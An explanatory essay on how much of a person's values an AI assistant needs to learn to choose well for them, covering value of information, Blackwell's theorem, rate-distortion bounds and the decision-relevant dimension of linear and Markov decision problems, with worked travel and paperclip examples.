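# How much of a person's values an assistant must learn to choose well for them

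## Choosing for someone whose values are only partly known

An assistant that chooses for someone else, whether a secretary, a travel agent or a piece of software, almost never knows everything that person cares about, and often does not need to. Decision theorists, economists and AI researchers have all tried to work out how much it needs to know, and the answer depends heavily on what the assistant can do.

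One test prompt in *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), a study of language models that pick among many options for a user, is a request for seats for two adults from Chicago to New York on an October weekend. A Friday flight has to leave after 12:30 p.m., but otherwise the travellers prefer earlier flights, and they would much rather fly non-stop. Together with each flight's price, airline and length, these preferences give the assistant nearly everything it could use. The travellers presumably also have views about religion, what they owe their parents, and whether they would rather be admired or left alone. These views do not affect the booking, because flights from Chicago to New York do not differ in those respects.

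In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose between real New York hotels. One pair consisted of a three-star hotel at $148 a night with a guest rating of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a rating of 8.2. To choose well between them, an assistant needs to know whether the second hotel's advantages are worth the extra $133 to the traveller, but not the exact dollar value the traveller puts on a star. An assistant that isn't told will still book one of them. GPT-5.4 chose the $148 hotel and Phi-4 Mini the $281 one, and over identical tasks their choices averaged $247 and $393 a night. Leaving a single trade-off unstated can therefore substantially raise or lower what the traveller pays.

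An assistant with more to do may need to know more about what the user values. In *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well software agents work with their users, the agent makes two to four bookings from among flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants, and must find out through conversation the preferences the user has not mentioned, such as a favourite airline or category of car. The list of preferences is now longer, but it still fits on a page. If the assistant can also pick the city and the dates, move the traveller's meetings, or ask an old friend for a spare room, it starts to matter how the traveller feels about missing a child's school play or owing favours. If it could rearrange the traveller's whole year, perhaps by turning down the job that makes the trip necessary, its choices would seem to affect most of what the person values. Whether the list keeps growing like this,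 and how fast, is disputed.

### The basic terms

The *principal* is the person on whose behalf the assistant acts. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the word for the human in its model, which it relates to the economics of employers and employees. The *option set* is all the actions or plans the assistant could carry out in a given situation. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) starts with the simplest case, in which the option set is fixed, the assistant already knows each option's effects, at least as probabilities, and only the principal's preferences are uncertain.

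A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number that says how good it is for the principal. (Boutilier writes "utility function" and scales it from 0 to 1; for present purposes the two are the same thing.) Researchers usually build the number up from *value features*, the separate respects in which outcomes matter to the principal, such as cost, travel time or privacy. Each feature has a *weight*, and in the most common form the reward is a weighted sum:

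reward = w₁ × cost + w₂ × hours of travel + w₃ × privacy + …

The weights on cost and hours will normally be negative. Doubling every weight changes no ranking, so only their relative sizes affect the choice. For instance, the ratio of w₂ to w₁ is how much money the traveller would pay to save an hour.

Before the assistant asks or observes anything, it has a *prior belief*, which is a probability for each reward function that the principal might have. The prior can be based on very little information. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) gives a language model the profile of one Swiss rail traveller, but no record of his past choices. He is between 39 and 54, earns more than 100,000 francs, and is used to first class. He is travelling on business without luggage, and his employer is sharing the fare. The model must estimate how many francs he would pay to save an hour, and how much more he would pay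 for an ordinary train than for a fast magnetic one if both took the same time.

*Regret* measures how much worse the chosen option is for the principal than the best one available. In a toy problem from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The principal values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the robot does not know it. The three options are therefore worth 90θ, 90(1 − θ) and 50. Making only paperclips is best when θ is above 5/9, making only staples is best when θ is below 4/9, and the mixture is best in between.

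So the robot only needs to know which of three intervals θ falls in. This is the *decision-relevant information* here, meaning the facts about the principal's values that could change which option is best. "θ is above 5/9" describes little of a person's preferences, but it picks the right option in every case it covers, so it is a *decision-sufficient value model* for this option set. If θ is 0.8 and the robot makes the mixture anyway, it produces a value of 50 instead of 72, a regret of 22.

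A robot that knows nothing about θ can still limit its regret by choosing the mixture. The mixture's regret never exceeds 40, whatever θ is, while the regret from choosing staples can reach 90. The *minimax regret* rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2009) adopt this rule in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* for cases where the assistant knows only a range of possible rewards.

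In the same toy problem, the human can make only two items: two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The human's best choice depends only on whether θ is above or below one half. At θ = 0.52 the human should make two paperclips, but the robot should make the mixture, because 90 paperclips are worth only 46.8, less than the mixture. Knowing only that θ is above one half is therefore enough for the human to choose well, but not for the robot, which can make many more items.

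More power does not always require more knowledge. The loss in this example is small (3.2), and the robot needs more precise knowledge of the old feature but no knowledge of a new one. If the robot could make 100 of a single item instead of 90, its threshold would return to one half, even though it would be more powerful. The knowledge required depends on how the options differ from one another, and a larger option set may or may not make those differences harder to judge.

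### Choices that unfold over time

Booking a flight is a single choice, but a trip involves a series of choices, each of which changes what is possible afterwards. The standard model for such a series is the *Markov decision process*. Its *states* describe how things stand at a given moment (the traveller is in Chicago, the ticket is bought, there is a storm over New York), and its *actions* are the things the assistant can do in each state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities that an action taken in one state will lead to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the traveller got there. A *reward function* scores each action in each state. A *policy* specifies what to do in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count for somewhat less.

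Regan and Boutilier explain why people struggle to write down a reward function. They have to turn a sense of good and bad into exact numbers for every state and action. They also tend to confuse how good a state is in itself with how good the states it leads to are. For example, a traveller who says they like the 6 a.m. train may hate the train and like being on time. An assistant that records a preference for early trains will choose wrongly as soon as there is another way to be punctual.

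Boutilier points out that when an outcome cannot happen in a given situation, its utility has no bearing on the decision. He adds that some relevant facts make too little difference to be worth asking about. The theory of the *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, makes this idea exact. In a Markov decision process, the dynamics account for much of what the assistant can ignore. Combined with rough bounds on the rewards, they can be enough to prove that some regions of the state space are worse than others whatever the exact rewards are, and the assistant can then ignore the details inside the worse regions.

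The assistant can leave the rewards of unreachable states unlearned only while the dynamics and its available actions stay the same. A new action may make some of those states reachable, and their rewards would then matter to its choices.

### Imprecise weights and missing features

An assistant's understanding of its principal can fall short in two ways, and one can lead to much worse results than the other.

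The milder failing is imprecision, where the assistant knows that the traveller cares about cost, time and comfort but is unsure how much weight to give each. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study this with a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. The person demonstrating carefully keeps the mug away from the laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to the human. An apple on the table is irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its estimate for the human and starts again there with no opinion, and assumes a weight near zero for the apple. Because it can tell that the weight for the human is the uncertain one, it then shows the person two movements that differ in their distance from the human and asks which is better.

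All of this assumes that someone has given the robot a list of candidate features that includes "distance to the human". *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes any finite list of features as a truncation of an infinite collection, so the choice of list determines which reward functions the robot can ever learn.

Leaving a feature off the list is therefore the worse failing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot whose owner wants it to carry cups close to the table. None of the objectives the robot can consider includes distance from the table. When the owner pushes the arm down, the robot interprets the push as evidence about the objectives it does have, and learns something false. Carefully tracking uncertainty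 does not help, because the robot is uncertain only about which of its hypotheses is right and never considers that they may all be wrong. In the weighted sum, a missing feature is equivalent to a weight that the assistant is certain is zero, so no evidence can change it.

Bobu and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect when none of the objectives it considers fits its owner. The usual model of human behaviour in this field assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them, with some noise. A number β measures how little noise there is. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect choice. Most researchers fix β beforehand, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the objective. If the owner's pushes look close to random under every objective the robot considers, the likely explanation is that its set of objectives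 is too small, rather than that the owner is acting at random. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) turns this into a procedure in which the robot stops adjusting its weights once the estimate of β drops below a threshold, and starts learning a new feature instead.

The robot does not always detect that a person wants something outside the set of values it considers. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this set may still explain the person's behaviour fairly well, in which case the robot treats the mismatch as noise. They expect this more often when the set is rich, because a rich set can explain almost anything. For example, a traveller who keeps rejecting hotels because her colleagues stay there could easily look like one who is fussy about price.

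If the assistant is unsure only about the weights, it can calculate how bad its choice might be, as the robot with the staples could, but that calculation is unreliable if it is missing a feature the person cares about. The assistant may find that its choice has zero regret under every weighting it considers possible and still book the traveller into a hotel she would have wanted to avoid.

### Two positions on very capable assistants

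Much of the interest in this question comes from the prospect of AI systems that can do far more than the people they work for. *Intent alignment* means that such a system tries to do what its principal wants it to do. The researcher Paul Christiano set out the idea in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) and used the term this way in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). On his definition, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them is aligned even if the principal prefers oranges, because it is trying to serve the principal's wishes. It would also consider whether to ask first, based on how much the choice matters, how sure it is and how annoying the question would be. The definition does not require it to know all of the principal's values. *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* contrasts this with a much larger target,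 an AI that acts as a sovereign on its own values, which have to be close enough to human ones.

One position is that the gap between the two aims remains however capable the assistant becomes. The assistant can learn what the principal is trying to do now, such as schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. It can also learn a few stable general wishes, such as staying in control of one's own AI systems, and ask about the rest as it comes up. Another position is that the gap closes because a more capable assistant has more ways of reaching any goal, and more of those ways disturb something the principal cares about but never mentioned. On this view, the assistant eventually needs to know all of a person's values to choose safely.

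Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* is the best-known source for the second position, though he has since added a note that the essay is about the complexity of the values a superintelligence would need to *have*, not about whether it could learn them. Christiano partly supports both positions in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. He doubts that anything short of learning a person's long-term values will be enough in the long run, but argues that narrower learning can achieve much more than it first appears to. If the first position is right, AI developers can aim for intent alignment without teaching their systems most human values. If the second is right, intent alignment and learning human values may converge as aims for the most capable systems.

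Each kind of evidence can address only part of this disagreement. A proof can establish exactly what an assistant needs to know for a fixed set of features, options and dynamics, but not that the list of features is complete. In a simulation, the researcher writes the principal's true reward function, so they can add options or delete a feature and measure the regret directly, though the principal is invented. Data on real people's choices and ratings can show how many separate factors their preferences vary along, but only for the kinds of options those people faced. There is little to observe yet about assistants far more capable than anyone they serve, so claims about them rest mostly on informal argument. Such argument can expose assumptions hidden in the formal models, but it cannot measure how quickly the number of relevant values grows.

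## Proofs about what information on values is worth

An assistant can calculate how much it would gain by learning a person's values if it has a fixed list of options and a probability for each set of values the person might hold. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the calculation in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it further in 1966. They mostly considered uncertain facts, such as what a rival will bid for a contract, but the same calculation applies to uncertainty about what somebody wants.

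Let θ stand for the principal's values, and u(a, θ) for how good option a is for someone with those values. The *expected value of perfect information* is

VPI = E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ E[ u(a, θ) ]

where E means the average over the assistant's prior belief about θ. An assistant that learns θ and then chooses can expect the left-hand quantity. One that has to choose before knowing θ can expect only the right-hand one.

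Suppose the choice is between a flight and a train. The flight is worth 10 to a traveller who doesn't mind emissions and 2 to one who does, and the train is worth 6 to both. The assistant thinks there is a 0.7 probability that this traveller doesn't mind. Without asking, it books the flight, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 on average. If it asks first, it books the flight for a traveller who doesn't mind and the train for one who does, which gives an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. The answer is therefore worth 1.2 on average, and the assistant should ask if the time and annoyance of the question would take away less than 1.2.

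Now suppose the train is slow and worth only 1. Emissions still take 8 points off the flight for a traveller who minds them, but even that traveller is better off flying. The assistant therefore books the flight either way, and the answer is worth nothing.

VPI can never be negative. Whatever θ turns out to be, the best option for that θ is at least as good as the one the assistant would choose blind, because the blind choice is one of the options. Averaging over θ preserves the inequality, and VPI is the difference between the two averages. VPI is zero only if the blind choice is already a best option for every θ the assistant considers possible, so no answer would change it. Otherwise, VPI is positive and equals the expected regret of choosing blind. In the example, the assistant has a 0.3 chance of booking a flight worth 2 when it could have booked a train worth 6, so VPI is 0.3 × 4 =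 1.2.

### Imperfect answers

People's answers are often imperfect evidence of what they want. Suppose the assistant gets only a hint about the traveller's attitude to emissions, and the hint is right 80% of the time whichever attitude she has. Acting on it gives 8.0 on average, so the hint is worth 0.4. A hint that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. If it suggested that the traveller minds emissions, the assistant would still put the probability that she doesn't at about 0.61, and the flight is the better choice whenever that probability is above one half. In this example, a hint has to be right more than 70% of the time to have any value.

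*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) gives the general argument for why imperfect information can be worthless but not harmful. Let p be the assistant's probability that the traveller doesn't mind emissions. The flight is worth 2 + 8p and the train 6. The best achievable payoff stays at 6 until p reaches one half and then rises, so its graph against p is convex, meaning that it only bends upwards. A hint moves p up or down, but the possible new values of p average out to the old one. Because the curve is convex, the average payoff at the new values cannot be lower than the payoff at the old one. If all the new values lie on the same straight piece of the curve, the two payoffs are equal and the hint is worth nothing.

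This guarantee covers only a single decision maker who gets the information for free. It can fail when other people react. For example, an airline that discovers how much the traveller hates trains may raise its fare. The guarantee also assumes that the assistant's list of value features is complete.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, were among the first to apply this theory to a person's utilities. They start from the premise that a rational decision requires full knowledge of the affected person's utility function, then propose a method for deciding with partial knowledge. The method starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, which might be learned from a population of similar people, and scores each possible question by its value of information for the decision.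 Questioning stops when the expected loss from the current recommendation falls below a preset threshold. That expected loss is the VPI of everything still unknown about the person's utility function.

Scoring questions one at a time can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose a package holiday is worth 10 to someone who likes both sleeping on trains and eating early, and nothing to anyone else, while an ordinary holiday is worth 6 to everybody. A person has an even chance of having each taste, independently of the other. If the assistant asks only about trains and the answer is yes, the package is worth 5 on average, still less than 6. The same is true of the question about meals, so neither question is worth anything by itself. Asking both raises the expected result from 6 to 7, but an assistant that looks only one question ahead would ask neither.

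Boutilier treats the whole conversation as a single planning problem, modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process. The assistant cannot see the true state directly, in this case the person's utility function, and has to infer it. It can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a recommendation and end the conversation. A question can be worth asking despite its penalty because it makes later questions more useful. But planning over all possible conversations is much harder than scoring single questions.

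### Information for one decision and for every decision

VPI depends on the decision, but *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) compares sources of information across all decisions. An "experiment" in this sense is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the true state of affairs, so asking the traveller a question counts as one. One experiment is *more informative* than another if, for every possible set of actions and payoffs, a decision maker can do at least as well with it as with the other.

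Blackwell's theorem gives a single test for whether one signal is at least as useful as another across infinitely many possible decisions. The first signal passes if someone could produce the second by scrambling it without looking at the true state. For instance, an assistant with a 90% accurate yes-or-no hint can turn it into an 80% accurate one by reversing it at random one time in eight. Anything the assistant could do with the worse hint it can also do with the better one, so the better hint is at least as useful for every decision. Blackwell proved in 1951 that passing this test is always sufficient, but his proof that it is also necessary covered only cases with two possible states. Other mathematicians extended the result to signals with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the requirement that the outcomes be finite in number.

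Many pairs of questions cannot be ranked this way. Knowing whether the traveller minds emissions isn't enough to work out whether she minds flying at night. The answer about emissions may be the useful one for choosing between a train and a flight, and the answer about night flights may be the useful one for choosing between two departures on the same aircraft.

Blackwell's standard is extremely demanding for an assistant. Suppose a questionnaire were as good as complete knowledge of the principal's values for every conceivable decision. By the theorem, the assistant could then reconstruct those values by randomly scrambling the answers. Random scrambling cannot add information, so the answers must already determine the values. An assistant that must be ready for any choice therefore needs to know everything about its principal's values that could ever affect a choice.

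In *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?*, Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2025) fix the decision instead. They call a set of measurements sufficient if any two possible states of affairs that give the same measurements also have the same best options. If the train is worth 1, for example, no measurements are needed to choose between it and the flight. They consider this standard closer to practice than Blackwell's but mathematically more delicate, and they quote the statistician Lucien Le Cam's warning that such questions can become "complex or impossible". The next section covers their geometric solution for linear problems.

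Blackwell also introduced a weaker, intermediate comparison that covers only problems with a given number of possible decisions, k. A real assistant will face many decisions but not every conceivable one. The theorem does not settle how much it must know, which depends on how varied those decisions are.

### Counting the bits

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When the set of options is fixed, the number of options sets the maximum number of bits the assistant needs about the principal's values.

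The derivation takes two steps. Once there is a rule for breaking ties, the principal's values determine the best option, which we can call A*. If there are K options, then A* has at most K possible values. The average number of bits needed to identify it is its *entropy*,

H(A*) = −Σ P(A* = a) log₂ P(A* = a)

which is largest when every option is equally likely to be best, and then equals log₂ K. It follows that

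bits needed about the principal's values ≤ H(A*) ≤ log₂ K.

With 1,000 options, this comes to just under 10 bits. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans (about 1 followed by 30 zeros), it is at most 100 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store a dozen letters of text. Doubling the number of options raises the ceiling by one bit.

The complexity of the person's values does not appear in the bound. In the paperclip problem of the previous section, θ can be any number between 0 and 1, and writing it out exactly could take infinitely many digits. But if every value of θ is equally likely, the robot needs only about 1.4 bits on average to know which of its three options is best.

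The bound is weaker evidence than it seems that a partial value model can stay small. For example, a plan made up of 100 separate yes-or-no decisions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and the 100 bits are a list of the right decisions. The bound shows that instructions can be short if somebody already knows what to put in them.

Often nobody can say which plan is best, because the principal cannot foresee where each of 2¹⁰⁰ plans would lead, and the assistant, which may be able to, does not know her values. The question "Is the best plan in the first half of the list?" could yield a whole bit, but no person could answer it. She could easily say whether she minds emissions, but her answer might rule out half the list or nothing. So the assistant may have to ask far more than 100 questions that she can answer, even though 100 bits are enough to pick out one plan.

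Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, illustrate the optimistic case with a military outpost that reports to a command centre. The outpost has detailed weather readings and transcripts of intercepted enemy messages, but it only needs to send the surprising information that affects the centre's orders. This works because both sides can agree beforehand on which observations should lead to which orders. Working out that plan takes effort that the number of bits in the message doesn't measure.

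When the assistant has to discover the best option by trying things, it can need far more tries than the number of yes-or-no answers that would identify that option. Russo and Van Roy consider K options whose rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others. After t tries, the chance that the best option is among those tried is at most t/K. For 1,000 options, ten yes-or-no answers would be enough to name the best one, but ten tries have only a 1% chance of including it. Russo and Van Roy explain the difference by noting that in communication theory every bit is equally hard to send, whereas some bits may be much harder for a learner to get than others. When an assistant learns by trying options, the principal also has to live through every bad one.

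### Settling for nearly the best

An assistant that accepts a slightly worse choice can need fewer bits and less search. The mathematics comes from *rate-distortion theory*, which Claude Shannon developed for compressing messages when some loss of accuracy is tolerable. For decisions, the loss is regret. Russo and Van Roy define R(D) as the smallest number of bits about θ that allows a choice whose expected regret is at most D. R(0) is the information needed for the best choice, and R(D) falls as D rises.

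The choice between the flight and the train is simple enough to solve exactly. Booking the wrong one loses 4 points in either case. Always choosing correctly requires 0.88 bits on average, which is less than one because the assistant already has a good guess. Allowing an expected regret of 0.4 reduces this to 0.41 bits. (A fraction of a bit is an average over many travellers whose answers are encoded together.) At an expected regret of 1.2 the requirement is zero, because the assistant can achieve that without learning anything more about the traveller.

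The saving can be much larger when there are many options. In the problem with K independent rewards, Russo and Van Roy replace the best option with the first one on the list that comes within ε of it. As K grows, the number of bits needed to name the best option grows without limit, but the number needed to name this good-enough option approaches a fixed value, which by their formula is about 4.7 for ε = 0.1 and 8.1 for ε = 0.01. An assistant that tries the options in order can expect to find a good-enough one after about 1/ε tries, or ten for ε = 0.1, even if there are 2¹⁰⁰ options.

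This favorable result depends on a tenth of all options being within 0.1 of the top. If only one plan in a million were acceptable, the same formula would give about 21 bits, but finding such a plan by trial would take around a million attempts. The share of options that are good enough matters much more than the size of the list. People who worry about very capable assistants often think acceptable plans are rare, and in that case tolerating imperfection shortens the message much more than it shortens the search.

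Somebody also has to decide what counts as good enough. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, have the learner work this out for itself and revise it as it goes. At every step it picks a target choice that minimises

bits needed to learn the target + β × expected squared regret of the target

where the designer sets β. A low β favours targets that are easy to learn and a high β favours targets that are close to the best. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that over T rounds, with a suitable β, the total expected regret is at most

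2√(Γ × T × I) + 2Tε

for any target at all. Here I is the information needed to learn the target, ε is how far it typically falls short of the best option, and Γ is a ceiling on the squared regret the learner pays for each unit of information. A learner with too little time to find the best option can thus have a useful guarantee based on an easier target. In their simulations, which include a problem with 250 options, some settings of β even reached the best option more efficiently than Thompson sampling, a standard method that tries each option as often as it believes that option to be the best. The easier target left less to learn.

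Both papers study an unknown environment, meaning everything that determines the rewards, rather than a person's values specifically. The mathematics still applies if the reward is the principal's own verdict on each choice. Arumugam and Van Roy's follow-up, *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021), starts from the fact that fully identifying a complex environment could take infinitely many bits. It also improves on the first method, which chose good learning targets but gathered information about them inefficiently. The new method weighs the expected regret of each try against the expected information gained about the target.

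For an assistant with a huge option set, the most relevant result is one that Russo and Van Roy prove for linear rewards, the weighted sums of features described earlier. If there are p features and the assistant's uncertainty about their weights follows a bell curve, then

R(D) ≤ (p/2) log₂(1 + S/D²)

where S measures how widely the options differ, with most emphasis on the features whose weights are most uncertain. The number of options does not appear, and there may be infinitely many. With ten features and S = 1, about 33 bits are enough for an expected regret of 0.1. Halving that regret takes roughly ten more bits, or one per feature. If more power only gives an assistant more ways of combining the same ten features over the same range, the information it needs stays within this limit.

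New features are a different case, and so are differences between options that the features miss. Russo and Van Roy describe a website that chooses among an enormous number of advertisements. Each has known features, such as bright colours or a celebrity's picture, and some appeal of its own that the features don't capture. Russo and Van Roy warn that if a designer treats this individual appeal as noise to make the task a simple linear problem, popular learning algorithms can settle on advertisements that perform poorly.

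## Proofs about which value weights can change a linear choice

When a reward is a weighted sum of features, an exact rule determines which facts about the weights an assistant needs to know. Bennouna and colleagues proved this rule in 2025 for problems with three components.

The first is the option set, X. Each option x is a list of amounts, one per feature, and the assistant can mix options, for instance by spending half the budget on each of two plans. The second is the person's weights, w, which the assistant doesn't know. The value of an option is w·x, shorthand for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and so on. The third is the prior set, C, which contains every list of weights the assistant considers possible, with no probabilities attached. (The original theorem is about minimising a cost, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.)

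The assistant learns about the weights through measurements, each of which gives the exact value of some combination of features. For example, the question "How much more is a music lesson worth to you than a swimming lesson?" measures w₁ − w₂. The assistant must choose all its measurements before it gets any answers, as with a printed questionnaire.

### The theorem

A mixture of options is never worth more than the best option in it, so at least one corner of the option set is always best. Each corner has an *optimality cone*, the set of all weights for which that corner is best. It is a cone because multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no ranking. The cones cover all possible weights, and neighbouring cones meet where their two corners are worth the same.

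An assistant knows what to choose once it knows which cone contains the person's weights, because their exact position within the cone doesn't affect the choice. If the whole prior set lies inside one cone, the assistant needs no measurements. If the set overlaps several cones, the assistant needs enough measurements to determine which of them contains the weights.

Call an option a *reachable optimum* if it is best for at least one list of weights in the prior set. The theorem is that, for an open convex prior set, the measurements are sufficient exactly when they span the differences between reachable optima. In other words, the assistant must be able to work out how much any two reachable optima differ in value by scaling and adding its answers. The smallest number of measurements that can do this is

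d* = dim span{ x − x′ : x and x′ are reachable optima }

or the number of independent directions among those differences. Ye, Amin and Özdağlar (2026), in *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization*, call it the decision-relevant dimension. "Convex" means that the prior set contains the straight line between any two of its members. "Open" means that it has no hard edge, so a small enough change to the weights in any direction stays inside it.

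The proof has two halves, and each uses one of these conditions. For the first half, suppose the measurements span all the differences, but two lists of weights in the prior set give identical answers and have different best options. The straight line between the two lists stays inside the prior set because the set is convex, and the answers are the same all along it. At some point the line leaves the cone of an option x, and a neighbouring option x′ becomes better. The two options tie at the crossing, so both are reachable optima. Just past the crossing, the difference in their values has changed but the answers have not. This is a contradiction, because the measurements span the difference between x and x′, so the answers determine the difference in their values.

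For the second half, suppose the measurements miss one of the differences. Bennouna and colleagues show that any two reachable optima are linked by a chain of neighbours, each of which ties with the next for some weights in the prior set. The measurements must therefore miss at least one link. At weights where the two options in that link tie, a slight change in a direction that no measurement detects makes one option worse than the other. Because the prior set is open, it still contains the new weights if the change is small enough. The measurements give the same answers as before even though the set of best options has changed, so they were insufficient.

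Bennouna and colleagues prove that, for an open convex prior set, any measurements that always identify one best option also identify every option tied for best. An assistant therefore can't reduce the number of measurements it needs by looking for only one best option.

### Knowing nothing beforehand

If the assistant has no prior knowledge of the person's weights, they could be of any size, positive or negative. Every corner of the option set is then best for some weights, so the measurements must span every direction in which one feasible option can differ from another.

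An assistant can sometimes rank every option correctly without knowing everything about the weights. For example, an assistant might divide a person's 40 free hours among five activities. If every activity became worth one unit more per hour, every timetable would gain 40 units and the ranking would stay the same. Four measurements are therefore enough to rank the timetables, even though there are five weights. The assistant can also ignore the weight of any feature whose amount is zero in every option.

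If the assistant misses one of the relevant directions in this case, its regret can be arbitrarily large however it uses the answers it has, because the person's weights can be arbitrarily large in the unmeasured direction. A bounded prior set prevents this by limiting how much any difference between options can be worth.

### More options, more or fewer measurements

Suppose an assistant is choosing lessons for someone who would enjoy music, swimming and painting, so that all three weights are positive. The value of each kind of lesson is proportional to the number of lessons, and the assistant can mix packages. At first the assistant has two options, one music lesson (1,0,0) or one swimming lesson (0,1,0), and more packages become available one at a time.

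| Newly available | Options that can be best | Measurements needed (d*) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) | both | 1 |
| (0,0,1) | all three single lessons | 2 |
| (1,1,1) | (1,1,1) | 0 |
| (3,0,0) | (1,1,1) and (3,0,0) | 1 |
| (0,3,0) | (1,1,1), (3,0,0) and (0,3,0) | 2 |

When the choice is between a music lesson and a swimming lesson, the assistant only needs to know w₁ − w₂. Adding a painting lesson means it needs a second independent comparison. If a package with one lesson of each kind is added, the assistant has nothing left to learn, because all the weights are positive and the package therefore beats any lesson on its own. If three music lessons are then added as an option, the assistant needs to know whether 2w₁ is greater than w₂ + w₃, since that is when they are better than one of each. It can measure 2w₁ − w₂ − w₃ as one number, without finding out what swimming or painting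 is worth separately. Adding an option of three swimming lessons means it needs two independent comparisons again.

So adding options can raise or lower d*. New options raise it when they can be best and differ in a new direction from the options that could already be best. They lower it when they keep enough of the old options from ever being best.

d* never exceeds the number of value features, however many options there are. A list of ten weights has only ten independent directions, so ten measurements are enough whether there are a thousand options or 2¹⁰⁰. This bound is the best formal support for the claim that a partial value model can stay small.

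But this limits only how many measurements the assistant needs, not how precise they must be. Suppose 91 plans trade free time against income and form a quarter circle on a graph of the two, with one plan at each whole degree from 0 to 90. Two measurements are enough to choose among them, but they must be accurate enough to show which degree is closest to the direction of the person's weights. With ten times as many plans, the measurements would need to be about ten times as accurate.

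Bennouna and colleagues prove that an assistant still chooses optimally if its measurement errors are small enough. How small they must be depends on the person's weights. An error that is harmless for someone deep inside a cone can lead to the wrong choice for someone near a boundary, and packing more options into the same range brings the boundaries closer together. In the quarter-circle example, picking the plan next to the best one loses at most about 0.03% of the value, but it still counts as a failure under the theorem, which requires an exactly optimal choice.

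### Many components, few features

The 2025 theorem allows each component of an option to have an independent weight. A real plan may have thousands of components, such as individual purchases, whose value depends on a few features. The component weights then depend on one another, so the prior set is a lower-dimensional subset of the full space instead of an open region.

Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty*, extend the theorem to these slices. Their condition compares what the assistant needs to know with what it already knows plus what it measures:

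differences between reachable optima ⊂ directions already known + span of the measurements

The number of measurements still required, called the *missing information*, is d* minus the number of relevant directions that the prior set already fixes. It cannot exceed the number of dimensions in which the weights are uncertain. For a thousand holiday packages that a traveller values only by price, travel time and comfort, the missing information is at most three, even if each package has its own column in the calculation. If the traveller states all values in money, the weight on price is fixed and the limit falls to two.

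An assistant that asks as few questions as possible may have to ask about strange combinations, such as the value of two music lessons minus a swimming lesson and a painting lesson. In the extension, Bennouna and colleagues also show that the assistant can instead ask for the values of complete options, with at most one extra question. People may find whole holidays easier to judge than abstract combinations, although the theorem still requires each answer to be an exact number.

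The 2026 paper includes a version of the result for yes-or-no decisions, where the assistant cannot mix options and must take each component whole or leave it out. The same condition holds, but the relevant directions are harder to compute because the method for finding them no longer works.

### Plans that unfold over time

The theorem also applies to the Markov decision processes described earlier, because choosing a policy can be written as a linear problem. Regan and Boutilier use the standard way of doing this. For each state s and action a, let f(s,a) be the expected number of times the assistant takes that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. The total reward of a policy is then

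Σ r(s,a) f(s,a)

which is a weighted sum. The rewards r(s,a) are the unknown weights, and the visit frequencies f(s,a) are the amounts.

An assistant cannot choose the frequencies freely, because it can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state t,

Σₐ f(t,a) = α(t) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(t | s,a) f(s,a)

where α(t) is the probability of starting in t, γ is the discount on later rewards, and P gives the dynamics. There is one such equation per state.

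The number of measurements now follows by subtraction. This count is a derivation from the theorem, not a result that Bennouna and colleagues or Regan and Boutilier state. With |S| states and |A| actions in each, there are |S| × |A| frequencies. The |S| equations are independent of one another when γ is below 1, so each removes one direction in which policies can differ. If the assistant can reach every state and has no prior knowledge of the rewards, it needs

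|S| × |A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1)

measurements. With a single state, this is |A| − 1, the number of comparisons needed to rank |A| separate options.

If the reward depends only on the state, the count is much lower. Only the total visits to each state matter then, and these add up to 1/(1 − γ) under every policy. Policies can therefore differ in at most |S| − 1 directions, however many actions there are. (A reward function has other changes that leave every policy's rank the same, which a later section covers.)

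For 100 states and 5 actions, the assistant needs 400 measurements if rewards attach to actions and at most 99 if they attach only to states. With 50 actions, it needs 4,900 in the first case and still at most 99 in the second. So whether a more powerful assistant needs a larger value model depends partly on whether the person cares about means as well as ends. If a traveller cares only about where she is and when, her assistant can find another way to get her there without learning more about her values. But if she also cares how it does so, and would object to it lying to a ticket inspector, for example, it has to learn how she values each new action.

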